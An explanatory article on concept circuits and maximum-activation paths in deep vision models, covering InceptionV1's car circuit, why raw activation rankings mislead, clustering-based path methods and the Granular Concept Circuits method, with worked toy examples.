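# Concept Circuits and Maximum-Activation Paths in Deep Vision Models

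## Units, layers and circuits in a vision model

A concept circuit is a set of units in several layers of a neural network, joined by weighted links, that researchers take to represent one visual concept, such as a wheel, a striped texture or a dog's head. The networks are deep vision models, which pass an image through many layers to produce a label or some other description. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the intermediate steps by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the labels come out right, so people have to work out afterwards what the middle layers compute. One way to do this is with concept circuit methods, which pick out the units that respond strongly to an image, link them across layers and name what each one responds to. The simplest version joins the most active unit or units of each layer in layer order, which gives a maximum-activation path.

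### One image through a convolutional classifier

Much of the early work on circuits used one model, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet contest, in which programs assigned each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It is long obsolete as a classifier, but it is small enough to trace from input to output.

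The input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 pixels by 7 and three colours deep, which slides across the image two pixels at a time. At each stop the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. One filter therefore yields a grid of 112 × 112 numbers, its activation map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Each map is one channel of the layer's output, and the next layer treats the 64 channels as the first layer treated the three colours. For a filter that moves one position at a time, the activation of channel $c$ in layer $l$ at position $(x,y)$ is

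$$a^{l}_{c}(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_c+\sum_{k}\sum_{i,j}w_{c,k}(i,j)\,a^{l-1}_{k}(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $k$ runs over the channels of the layer below, $i$ and $j$ run over the filter's window, $w$ stands for the weights and $b_c$ is a constant. Taking the larger of zero and the sum is the rectified linear function, or ReLU. Negative weights let evidence against a pattern cancel evidence for it, but the output never falls below zero.

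In a convolutional network, a unit is one whole channel. Many papers say "neuron", which is ambiguous because *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses that word only for a channel at a single position. The difference matters because a channel on a 14 × 14 grid has 196 activations for one image, and ranking channels requires first reducing those to one number, such as the mean or the maximum.

Between some layers, the network applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window. The window moves two positions at a time, so the width and height of every map are halved. Across InceptionV1, the grid shrinks from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024. Most of the layers are "Inception modules", which run 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling branch side by side, then stack the results. The consecutive modules that circuit papers call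 mixed4b and mixed4c each have 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid.

At the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 remaining channels over its grid and multiplies the averages by a final matrix of weights to produce 1,000 class logits, one raw score per category. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A unit's effect on a class's logit can differ from its effect on that class's probability. *Feature Visualization* explains that a class can become more probable only because the evidence for other classes fell.

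### The same image through a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts the image into square patches instead of using sliding filters. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each list into a vector (also of length 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also has one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The model later computes its answer from this vector.

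The 197 vectors then go through twelve blocks, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. Each of its twelve heads computes how much weight each position gives to every other position, then takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold. Information can cross the whole image in the first block, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads only as far as the filters reach. The second part, the MLP block, processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden values, applies a smooth variant of ReLU, and compresses the result back to 768.

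Those hidden values are the transformer's units, and ViT-Base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them. The MLP applies the same weights at every position, so each unit has one activation per patch, and its 196 values can be laid out on a grid much like an activation map from mixed4c. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) draws the same parallel, treating a channel as the smallest unit of a convolutional network and a hidden dimension as the smallest unit of a transformer.

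Neither part of a block overwrites its input. Both add to it:

$$z'_{l}=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1}))+z_{l-1},\qquad z_{l}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{l}))+z'_{l}$$

Here $z_l$ is the set of vectors after block $l$, MSA is the attention part with all its heads, and LN is a rescaling step. The vector at each position is thus a running sum of everything the blocks have contributed so far. This sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing transformers in work on language models. Whatever an early block adds stays in the sum unless something later cancels it, so a unit in the tenth block can draw directly on the output of the second. In InceptionV1, by contrast, mixed4c receives only the output of mixed4b. This makes it much easier to identify what fed a unit in InceptionV1 than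 in a transformer.

### What it means for a unit to respond to a concept

A unit outputs numbers, and a person names the concept that the high-scoring images seem to share. That name can be wrong. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats such names as hypotheses and lists seven checks, which the researchers applied to a family of units in layer mixed3b that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Four of the checks concern inputs. Photographs that strongly activate a unit should contain curves at its preferred angle. An image that a computer optimises to raise the activation should turn into curves. Artificial curves should also activate the unit, but straight lines and sharp corners should not. When the researchers rotate a photograph, one unit should stop activating as its neighbour in the family starts. The other three checks concern weights. The unit's incoming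 weights should amount to a sensible method for detecting a curve, later units for shapes that involve curves (circles, spirals) should use its output, and weights set by hand to follow that method should reproduce its behaviour.

Identifying what a unit detects takes several checks because any one of them can mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image for unit 143 in mixed4a showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of optimised images, some without eyes, suggested fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

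Concepts tend to become larger and more complex in later layers. Google Research's 2017 announcement of *Feature Visualization* gives the usual order as edges, textures, patterns, then parts of objects. Two features of the architecture contribute to this. A unit in the first layer of InceptionV1 covers 7 × 7 pixels, enough for an edge or a patch of colour but little else, while units in later layers cover more of the image. Each layer also receives only the previous layer's output, so a wheel detector has to be built from simpler features such as curves and circles. None of these concepts is a training target. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article to *Zoom In*, notes that the network was optimised only to classify images, not to contain curve units.

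The catalogue in *Feature Visualization — Appendix* shows a less orderly progression than the slogan suggests. Mixed3a shows textures. Dog eyes and bookshelves appear in mixed4a, wheels and houses in mixed4c, and particular kinds of animal snout in mixed4d. But mixed4e still contains units for textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower, and in mixed5b, the last module, the optimised images are mostly collages that don't correspond to a clear idea. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt the whole account and have argued that vision networks rely mainly on texture and local structure. They also concede that people on both sides struggle to say how an object detector differs from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object.

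### The car circuit in InceptionV1

The best-known early circuit detects cars. Olah and colleagues made optimised images for individual units, found that unit 447 in mixed4c responds to cars, and then looked at where its input comes from. According to *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the three of mixed4b's 512 units with the largest weights into unit 447 (numbers 491, 237 and 373) also represent car features, namely wheels, windows and car bodies.

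The weights also carry a layout. A link between two channels is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position, and a positive number means that the earlier unit raises the later one when it is active at that spot. For the car unit, wheels count towards the bottom of the filter's field and windows towards the top. That is a description of a car which a person can read straight from the trained weights, and it goes well beyond the observation that unit 447 is active when a car is in view. (The reading involves one simplification. Many of the branches first squeeze the channels through a 1 × 1 filter and then apply a larger one. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU in between.)

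In the layer after unit 447, the network spreads the car signal over a number of units that seem to detect mainly dogs, and it has no pure car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since cars and dogs can still be distinguished in a later layer as long as they rarely appear in the same photograph. Superposition makes paths harder to trace, because a path that follows the car signal past unit 447 leads to units that most people would label "dog".

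### Lists, paths, circuits and heat maps

Suppose the network processes a photograph of a taxi. A list of active units might contain the wheel, window and car-body units in mixed4b and unit 447 in mixed4c. The list records which units were active, and perhaps how strongly, but doesn't include how they are connected.

A maximum-activation path is the same information arranged in layer order, with lines joining the entries. Nobody has measured whether the joined units affect each other, even though the lines look like a mechanism. For example, if the most active unit in mixed4b responded to tarmac and had a weight of nearly zero into unit 447, the path would still join the two.

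Each line in a circuit is an edge with a score, and that score can be wrong. Olah and colleagues used the network's weights, which are the same for every image. Rajaram and colleagues contrast this structural link with a functional one, which measures how much one unit influences another on a given set of images. The two can differ because a unit that is inactive on an image contributes nothing there, even if the weight on its connection is large.

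A heat map over pixels scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to some output, such as the "cab" logit. It might highlight the lower half of the taxi, but it doesn't show whether the network detected a wheel, a shadow or a stretch of road there. An activation map can look just like a heat map, although it shows only where a single unit was active.

### Why hand-tracing did not scale

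According to the introduction to the circuits articles in the online journal Distill, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, a number within reach of a group effort. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that his team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well" and had covered most of the early layers. The team said it had by then spent thousands of hours on individual units.

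There are far more links than units. Each of the 512 units in mixed4c can take input from all 512 in mixed4b, which makes 262,144 pairs between those two layers alone. Polysemantic units add to the work, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, there are 25 possible connections to separate using only one set of weights. The largest transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, ViT-Huge, has 32 blocks with 5,120 hidden values each, or 163,840 units. What was learned from InceptionV1 does not transfer to it unit by unit. Olah's talk listed the move to very large models as an open question. Five years later, Kwon and colleagues call the manual approach impractical at that scale.

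The hand method also depended on someone noticing the car unit and recognising wheels and windows in the pictures. An algorithm needs an explicit rule for both steps. Such rules exist (Rajaram and colleagues recovered all four units of the car circuit automatically), but they require a criterion for including a unit, and there are two quite different ones.

### Presence and use

One may want to know which concepts are present inside the model when it processes an image, or which of them the decision depended on. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* identified a gap between these two questions in earlier pictures of units, which showed what units detect but not how those units connect to what the network does in practice.

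Rajaram and colleagues mention, as a known failure, a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because there was snow in the picture. A snow unit may well be active for any snowy photograph, both in a classifier that relies on snow and in one that ignores it. Its activation therefore shows that snow is present (if "snow" is the right name for what the unit detects), but not whether the classifier uses it. Even strong activation is not reliable evidence of use. When Rajaram and colleagues compared the most active units for a concept with the units that scored highest on activation combined with influence on the next layer, the two sets differed widely, and they concluded that some units activate strongly while barely affecting the output. A moderately active unit with large outgoing weights can also have a considerable effect without ranking among the most active units.

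To show that a network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit and see whether the network's answer changes. Olah's talk gives an example from InceptionV1, where one of the dog units detects a head and neck facing right. Removing that unit made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

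## Picking the most strongly activated units in each layer

The simplest procedure for building a path needs only one run of the network. The researcher feeds in an image, records the activations in every layer and uses a pooling rule to reduce each channel's grid of activations to a single score:

$$s^{l}_{c}=\operatorname{pool}_{(x,y)}\;a^{l}_{c}(x,y)$$

The method then sorts each layer's channels by score, keeps the top $k$, and draws a line from each kept channel to every kept channel in the next layer. With $k=1$, this gives a single chain. With $k=5$ across the nine mixed layers of InceptionV1, it gives a mesh of 45 channels and 200 lines, with almost two million routes from the first layer to the last.

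Picking the most strongly activated units requires no labels or gradients, which explains much of its appeal. But researchers have to choose how to pool activations, how many units to keep, and what to compare each score with, and any of these choices can change which units end up on the path.

### Reducing a channel to one number

Suppose one channel on a 7 × 7 grid has a value of 10 at one position and zeros at the other 48, while another has a value of 2 everywhere. Pooling by the maximum ranks the peaked channel higher, at 10 to 2, but pooling by the mean ranks the flat channel higher, at 2 to 0.20. The L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) also favours the flat channel, at 14 to 10. Which rule is appropriate depends on the question. The maximum suits asking whether there is a wheel anywhere in the picture, and the mean suits asking how much of the picture is grass.

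*Summit* (2019), an early tool that drew graphs of active units for whole image classes in InceptionV1, scored each channel by its maximum activation because a mean could dampen the score of a relevant channel. In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) tried the L2 norm, the mean, the maximum and a sum of all values above a threshold. They found that every rule except the maximum worked about equally well for showing which images produce similar activations in a layer. Their tool takes the top fraction of channels for each image and measures how much two images' lists overlap. In one layer, it showed high overlap between tiger sharks and white sharks. However, it scores channels by absolute value before the ReLU, so a strongly negative channel counts as highly active even though a ReLU would output zero for it.

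The pooling rule also visibly affects results in real networks. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped ImageNet photographs by their activations in an early layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. When they used the maximum, pictures with an artificial white background were grouped with photographs that merely had white regions. When they used the mean and standard deviation, most of the white-background pictures formed their own group.

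### How many units to keep

*Summit* describes two problems with a fixed $k$. If one channel dominates a layer, the list still includes $k-1$ others, and if many channels are about equally active, the cut-off arbitrarily excludes most of them. *Summit* instead scales the scores in each layer to add up to one, then takes the highest-scoring channels until their scores total 3%. In a layer of 512 equally active channels, that keeps about fifteen. It repeats this for every image of a class and counts how often each channel is selected, so one unusual image has little influence. *Summit* also scores the links between channels in adjacent layers rather than just connecting the top channels. It applies the later channel's filter to the earlier channel's map alone and takes the maximum of the result, so the score depends on the network's weights as well as its activations.

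In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) represented each layer by a single channel. They traced how each pixel spreads through the filters of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, and calculated what share of the image each channel accounts for. The channels with the largest share in each layer form what they call the image's main pathway. The main pathways of six images from one category of CIFAR, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, coincided at some layers, while those of images from different categories did not. However, six images is a small sample, and the overlap could come from a shared background rather than a shared object.

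A path can also branch when a layer yields more than one unit. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that follows each of these units separately. For a picture of a fox, the method found two paths, which picked out features such as the eyes and an ear.

### A path that misses the decision

The basic procedure can fail even when every step works as intended, as a small network shows. The first layer has three units, whose activations for some image are A = 8, B = 5 and C = 2. The second layer has two units, D = B + 0.5C = 6 and E = A = 8. The logit equals D, which is 6. E might contribute to the logit of another class, but it has no effect on this one.

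A is the most active unit in the first layer and E in the second, so the maximum-activation path runs from A to E. Setting A to zero changes E but leaves the logit at 6. Setting B to zero cuts the logit to 1, and setting C to zero cuts it to 5. The table also gives each unit's usual range over a dataset, assuming C is close to 2 for most images.

| Unit | Activation for this image | Usual range | Drop in the logit when the unit is set to zero |
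|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 to 9 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 to 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | about 2 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 1 to 2 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 7 to 9 | 0 |

The line from A to E represents a real connection, since A fully determines E, but it leads away from the output in question. Rajaram and colleagues found units like A in real networks.

### Why raw activations are not comparable

A's lead over B may not even reflect anything that the network computes. Suppose a unit's activation is $h=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$ and it feeds the next layer through a weight $v$. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by any positive number $c$, and divide the outgoing weight by $c$. Since

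$$\max(0,\;c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=c\,\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)=c\,h,\qquad \frac{v}{c}\,(c\,h)=v\,h$$

the next layer receives exactly what it received before. The unit's activation is $c$ times as large, and the network's output is the same for every possible image.

In the small network, suppose we double B's incoming weights and bias and halve its weight into D. B becomes 10, and D is still 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If we then double D's incoming weights and halve its weight into the logit, D becomes 12 and the logit stays at 6. The maximum-activation path now runs from B to D instead of from A to E, even though the network computes the same function.

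*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a line-by-line proof for fully connected networks, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) covers networks with pooling and skip connections. In a convolutional layer, the scaling factor $c$ multiplies a channel's whole filter. Choosing a separate $c$ for each unit can put a layer's active units in any order. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing superfluous units, shows that rankings by the variance of a unit's activations have the same problem. It instead scores a unit by how much the logits would change, and rescaling does not change that ranking.

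*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states the theorem for feedforward ReLU networks without normalisation layers. Many convolutional networks normalise each channel before the ReLU, but they usually then apply a learned multiplier and offset, and scaling both by $c$ has the same effect. Vision transformers use a smooth variant of ReLU that does not satisfy the equation, so the exact argument fails for them, but nothing forces their units onto a common scale either.

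Training doesn't set scales at random. A penalty on large weights, for example, favours the value of $c$ at which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. The ranking therefore partly reflects the training recipe, and this gives no reason to expect that the unit with the largest activation matters most.

### Ranking a unit against its own activations

One remedy is to compare a unit with itself. Given a reference set of images $X$, the unit's percentile for image $x$ is the share of reference images on which it scored lower:

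$$p_c(x)=\frac{\big|\{x'\in X: s_c(x')<s_c(x)\}\big|}{|X|}$$

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by $c$ changes both sides of the inequality equally, so the percentile stays the same. Bäuerle and colleagues use a simpler correction, dividing each unit's activations by the largest absolute value it reaches over the data. They point out that a 1 from a unit that ranges from 0 to 1 may matter as much to later layers as a 10 from a unit that ranges from 0 to 10. Division also cancels $c$ and keeps more information than the percentile about how strong an activation is, but a single extreme image can set a unit's scale.

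In the small network, A's activation of 8 is ordinary for A, but B's activation of 5 is far above B's usual range, so percentile ranking picks B. It picks D in the second layer for the same reason. The decision depends on the resulting path from B to D.

That success is partly luck, since percentiles contain no information about later layers. If the logit were equal to E instead of D, percentile ranking would still pick B and D, though neither would affect the logit. A percentile measures how unusual an activation is. This is often more useful than raw strength, because a unit that is equally active for every image can't explain why the network treats one image differently from the rest.

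Percentiles also exaggerate the importance of units that rarely activate. A unit that outputs zero for 999 of 1,000 images reaches the 99.9th percentile with an activation of 0.01. A unit's percentile depends on the reference set, too. A car unit's response to a taxi would rank much higher among general photographs than among pictures of traffic.

### Grouping images by a whole layer's activations

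All these rankings treat units one at a time. Bäuerle and colleagues object that a layer can represent something through a combination of units, and that a search for the highest activations will miss it. Their example is a zebra, which a layer might represent through units for animals, legs and stripes. If the stripe unit is the most active for both a zebra and a deckchair, a path with one unit per layer can't distinguish them in that layer. A larger $k$ helps, but it still discards moderate activations and the information that some units are inactive.

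Bäuerle and colleagues describe each image by the activations of every unit in a layer, pooled and divided by each unit's maximum, and group images with similar descriptions. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense clusters and doesn't need a preset number of groups. As they followed a photograph of a moving van through ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, it was grouped with objects in nature, then vehicles, then moving vans. A late layer of a related network had a group of images of people holding fish, and almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench show people holding the fish. The groups depend on which images are used. Early layers yield fewer groups, and these are harder to interpret. The researchers recommend the method for exploration and say that it cannot evaluate a model quantitatively.

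*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) groups activation vectors into clusters and links the clusters across layers. It runs k-means separately on each layer, which places a preset number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each image then belongs to one cluster per layer, and the strength of a link between two clusters in successive layers is the number of images they share. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, İrsoy and Alpaydın used 30 clusters for the second layer of a small network and 15 for the third. Four clusters, corresponding to four ways of writing a zero, all led to the same cluster in the next layer, and these four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros.

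Rare paths pointed to unusual examples, such as the 0.14% of zeros that passed through a cluster made up mostly of sixes. The results on photographs of faces were harder to interpret. Two clusters led to the label "rosy cheeks", and hair colour distinguished them. Like the links in a maximum-activation path, these links show only what occurs together.

### Cluster Paths

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) build on that method and add ways to measure how well it works. They store the centres from k-means and assign a new image to the nearest centre in each chosen layer. A path is the resulting list of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1. They omit the earliest layers of convolutional networks and choose the smallest number of clusters after which adding more does little to help the path predict the network's answer.

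In one experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell cats from dogs in photographs where, 90% of the time, cats came with a red patch and dogs with a blue one. The network scored 96.5% on pictures with this pattern and 54% when the patch colours were random. Of 10,000 images, 4,578 followed one path, and all but two of those had a blue patch. Another path held 4,572 images, all but five of them with a red patch. This is good evidence that the paths can expose a shortcut, at least one this obvious. They also report purity, the share of images on a path that belong to its most common class, averaged over paths and weighted by path size. Purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when they randomised the colours. This drop adds less evidence than it seems to, because the last layer on each path is the network's output, so purity should follow accuracy closely.

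Faithfulness was measured by training a random forest to predict the network's answer from the path alone. The task was to sort photographs of celebrities into bald, black, blond, brown and gray hair. With five clusters in the output layer, that layer alone gave 71% agreement with the network, and the full path gave 81%. Raising the number of output clusters to 15 brought agreement to about 90% but tripled the number of possible paths. The hidden layers alone gave 78%, perhaps the most informative figure. The output layer already contains the answer (the class with the largest logit), so its 71% mainly shows how much information k-means discards.

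This agreement shows that one can predict the answer from the path, but not that the network relies on whatever a person sees in the clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as correlational. There is also no obvious way to repeat the test from the small network, in which setting B to zero changed the logit, because a cluster is a region in activation space and has no single unit to switch off.

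The pictures on a path can still suggest what to test. Two of the gray-hair paths differed only in the first clustered layer. One contained men in formal suits, while the other showed both men and women and had more pink and yellow tints. A blond-hair path full of warm, earthy backgrounds included several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond.

Small changes to an image often change its path. Shifting the celebrity photographs by up to 5% of their width and height reduced the average agreement between old and new paths to about 81%, while a 10° rotation alone reduced it to 92%. Accuracy in this test was 100% on the unaltered images and stayed above 90% in both cases. Kroeger and Bindschaedler take this as a sign that a network's internal representations drift before its answers change. A lack of pooling may explain some of the change in paths. The first layer they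 clustered was an unpooled 8 × 8 grid with 64 channels, so a feature that moves to a neighbouring position counts as a different activation. Bäuerle and colleagues pool over positions to avoid this.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to ViT-Base, using the 768 values of the class token after three of the twelve blocks, plus the output. These values belong to the residual stream, so they aren't units in the way MLP hidden values are. With 20 clusters for each of the three blocks and 100 for the output, there are 800,000 possible paths, of which 28,712 occurred. They see this as evidence that the model mostly uses a small fraction of the paths, but 150,000 images couldn't have filled more than 19% of them. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. The others averaged fewer than three images each, which is very little to base a concept on. Kroeger and Bindschaedler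 didn't normalise the activations, so the values with the widest range have the most influence on which cluster an image joins.

Their best numerical results come from using rare paths to detect images unlike the training data. The detector ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one with probability 0.97 for each of the networks trained on faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10, compared with 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79 respectively for the best competing method. They tuned the number of clusters on images from a collection that also supplied one of the seven sets of unfamiliar images, which may have helped a little. For this task, they also replaced each layer's activations with six summary statistics, including the maximum, mean and variance. A detector built on these statistics can detect unusual activity in a layer, but it discards the identity of every unit.

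## Linking active units forward into concept circuits

A line in a maximum-activation path shows only that two units were active for the same image. Granular Concept Circuits (GCC), a method that Kwon and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, measures how strongly units are linked. It takes a unit that responds unusually strongly to an image, sets its activation to zero and records which units in the next layer weaken. It repeats this with those units, layer by layer, until no strong links remain. Each starting unit, called a root unit, has its own circuit, so one image can produce many circuits.

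### Choosing the root units

A unit is a root unit if its activation for the image ranks in the top 1% of its own activations over the whole dataset. This is percentile ranking with a cut-off, so it has the same bias towards units that rarely activate. In the small network used earlier, where D = B + 0.5C, E = A and the logit equals D, the root units would probably be B and D, the two that percentile ranking picked.

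Kwon and colleagues report in their supplement that relaxing the cut-off to the top 10% produces more circuits and a wider variety of concepts, but that some of these circuits start from units that respond only moderately to the image and may have little to do with it.

The 1% rule makes each unit a root for the 1% of images that activate it most, so on average 1% of all units are roots for a given image. In ResNet50, Kwon and colleagues analyse the outputs of 16 successive blocks, which have 15,104 channels in total, so an average image should have about 150 root units. Yet three of their ResNet50 examples have 11, 17 and 20 circuits. Some root units may have no strong links, and others may end up inside circuits that began in an earlier layer, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

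### Measuring how a unit affects the next layer

The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures the strength of a link. Let $a^l$ be the activations of layer $l$ for the image, and let $\hat a^l$ be the same activations with one source unit set to zero. The method runs the next layer, $f^{l+1}$, on both and compares the results for each target unit $i$:

$$\tilde S_i=\max\big(0,\;f^{l+1}_i(a^l)-f^{l+1}_i(\hat a^l)\big),\qquad S_{NS,i}=\frac{\tilde S_i}{\sum_j \tilde S_j}$$

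Suppose a wheel unit feeds four units with activations of 10, 6, 4 and 3, and that setting the wheel unit to zero changes these to 4, 5, 4 and 4. The falls are 6, 1, 0 and −1. Clipping turns the last into zero, and dividing by the total of 7 gives scores of 0.86, 0.14, 0 and 0. (The formula treats each activation as a single number and leaves open how to pool the fall over positions.)

Clipping removes every link through which one unit suppresses another. If the wheel unit suppressed a dog unit, switching the wheel unit off would make the dog unit more active, and clipping would set the link's score to zero. A granular concept circuit therefore can't show evidence against a concept, although negative weights are ordinary in these networks.

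Dividing by the total also discards the size of the effect. If a source affects only one target, that link gets a score of 1 whether the source lowers the target by 0.1 or by 10. The scores show how a source's influence divides among its targets, so one can't use them to compare links from different sources.

The strength of a link depends on the scale of the target unit but not on that of the source. Suppose switching off a unit lowers one target by 4 and another by 2. If we rescale the second target by a factor of 4, without changing what the network computes, the drops become 4 and 8, and the second target now has the stronger link. This applies directly to VGG19, one of the networks in the paper, because it is a plain stack of ReLU layers with some pooling.

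Kwon and colleagues also remove only one source at a time, since testing every combination of $N$ units would take $2^N$ runs. They describe this as a first-order approximation, and it misses units that can substitute for each other. Suppose P and Q both have an activation of 5 and a target outputs P + Q, capped at 5. Setting either one to zero leaves the target at 5, so both links score zero, although removing both units would reduce the target to zero. ResNet50's blocks have three convolutions each, which is enough to compute a cap like this.

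### Comparing the images that activate two units

A strong link can join two units that a person would give unrelated names. The Semantic Flow Score is meant to filter out such links. It takes the $k$ images in the dataset that activate the source most, $T_s$, and the $k$ that activate the target most, $T_t$, and measures what share of them the two lists have in common:

$$S_{SF}=\frac{|T_s\cap T_t|}{k}$$

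If 6 of the source's top 10 images are also among the target's top 10, the score is 0.6. On their project page, Kwon and colleagues show a root unit with strong links to two targets. They keep the target that continues the concept "Fluffy Hair" and discard the other, whose top images overlap too little with the root unit's.

The paper calls such discarded links spurious, but that seems like the wrong word. Setting the source to zero weakened the target, so the network does use the connection on this image, but people can't easily interpret it. The filter makes circuits more readable by leaving out part of what the source unit does.

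Despite its name, the score has no direction. Because both lists have the same length, swapping source and target gives the same value. Unlike the sensitivity score, it also does not depend on the image under study. Two units can pass because both respond to fur across the dataset, even if the link between them on this image carries something else.

Polysemantic units cause the opposite problem. For example, unit 55 in mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. If three of its ten top images showed cars, a unit that responded only to cars couldn't score above 0.3 with it, however strongly that unit contributed to unit 55's car response. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a strict cut-off could remove valid links for this reason.

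### From single links to a circuit

Each score needs a cut-off. For the sensitivity score, Kwon and colleagues use peak-over-threshold, a statistical method for extreme events. Removing one source barely affects most units in the next layer and strongly affects a few, so the scores have a long tail. The method first sets a preliminary threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the scores, and then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts $Y$ by which the highest scores exceed it:

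$$P(Y>y)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi\,y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ describes how widely the excesses spread, and $\xi$ describes how slowly the tail thins out. The fitted curve estimates how rare a score of any size is, so the cut-off can adapt to each set of scores. In a block with 2,048 channels, the 95th percentile leaves about 100 candidates.

The cut-off for semantic flow is the average score of all units in the target layer, which may be very lenient. Suppose $k$ is 10, and 100 of 2,048 target units each share one top image with the source while the rest share none. Those 100 units each score 0.1, and they all pass because the average is only about 0.005. How lenient the rule is in practice depends on $k$, which the paper doesn't state.

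With these cut-offs, the algorithm builds a circuit as follows:

1. Put the root unit in a queue.
2. Take a unit from the queue and compute both scores for every unit in the next layer.
3. Keep the units that reach both cut-offs, add their links to the circuit with the sensitivity scores as weights, and put the new units in the queue.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Only the root unit has to be unusually active. Later units join the circuit because of their links, so a circuit can include a moderately active unit that ranking by activation would miss. The method repeats this process for each remaining root unit of the image and stores the links it computes, so that it can reuse them when another circuit passes through the same unit. One can then merge all the circuits into a single graph for the whole image.

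After the first link, the algorithm never compares a unit with the root unit. If each unit shares 6 of its 10 top images with the next, the first and third may have only 2 in common, and the first and fourth may have none. The concept can therefore change completely over the circuit even if every link looks coherent.

### What the circuits look like

For a photograph that ImageNet labels "scoreboard", Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits in ResNet50 and described three of them, for the background sky, flags and a clock. A circuit for a peacock begins with units for broad areas of blue, continues with blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ends with blue patterns on decorative objects. They also applied the method to a network trained on 200 bird species, where one circuit starts with red and orange on part of a bird and ends with the colour covering the whole bird.

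In ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that uses 32 × 32 pixel patches, a circuit for a cauliflower starts with units that respond to round shapes such as a ball, a flower and a hot-air balloon. Later units respond to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. Kwon and colleagues describe this as a concept becoming more specific, but it could also be the kind of drift that the algorithm permits. They wrote the unit descriptions by hand after looking at four images per unit, and they chose which circuits to show.

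In Kwon and colleagues' example diagrams for ResNet50, channel 861 appears in four consecutive blocks, and channels 618, 1374, 1617 and 1804 each appear in all of the last three blocks. This repetition may reflect ResNet50's skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Within a group of blocks of equal width, a skip connection copies each channel directly to the channel with the same number in the next block. Switching a channel off in one block removes that copy from the next, so the two channels should be strongly linked even if the convolutions did nothing of interest. Their top images should also overlap.

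Some of the links in these circuits are therefore probably a feature passing through unchanged. They describe the network accurately, but they don't show simpler concepts combining into a more complex one, as the wheels, windows and car bodies did in InceptionV1's car circuit. The diagrams also contain links between different channel numbers, which are better evidence of concepts combining.

For transformers, the method treats the hidden values of each block's MLP as units and links units only between successive blocks. The circuit therefore omits direct links from much earlier blocks, even when a unit uses their output through the residual stream.

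### Strong links that don't affect the decision

In the small network, setting A to zero lowers E from 8 to 0 and leaves D unchanged, so the link from A to E gets a sensitivity score of 8/8 = 1. Their semantic flow is also 1, because E always equals A and the same images activate both most strongly. On the original image, A isn't active enough to be a root unit. If another image raises A to 12 and leaves B and C unchanged, A qualifies. The method then draws a circuit from A to E, even though neither unit affects the logit, which is still 6.

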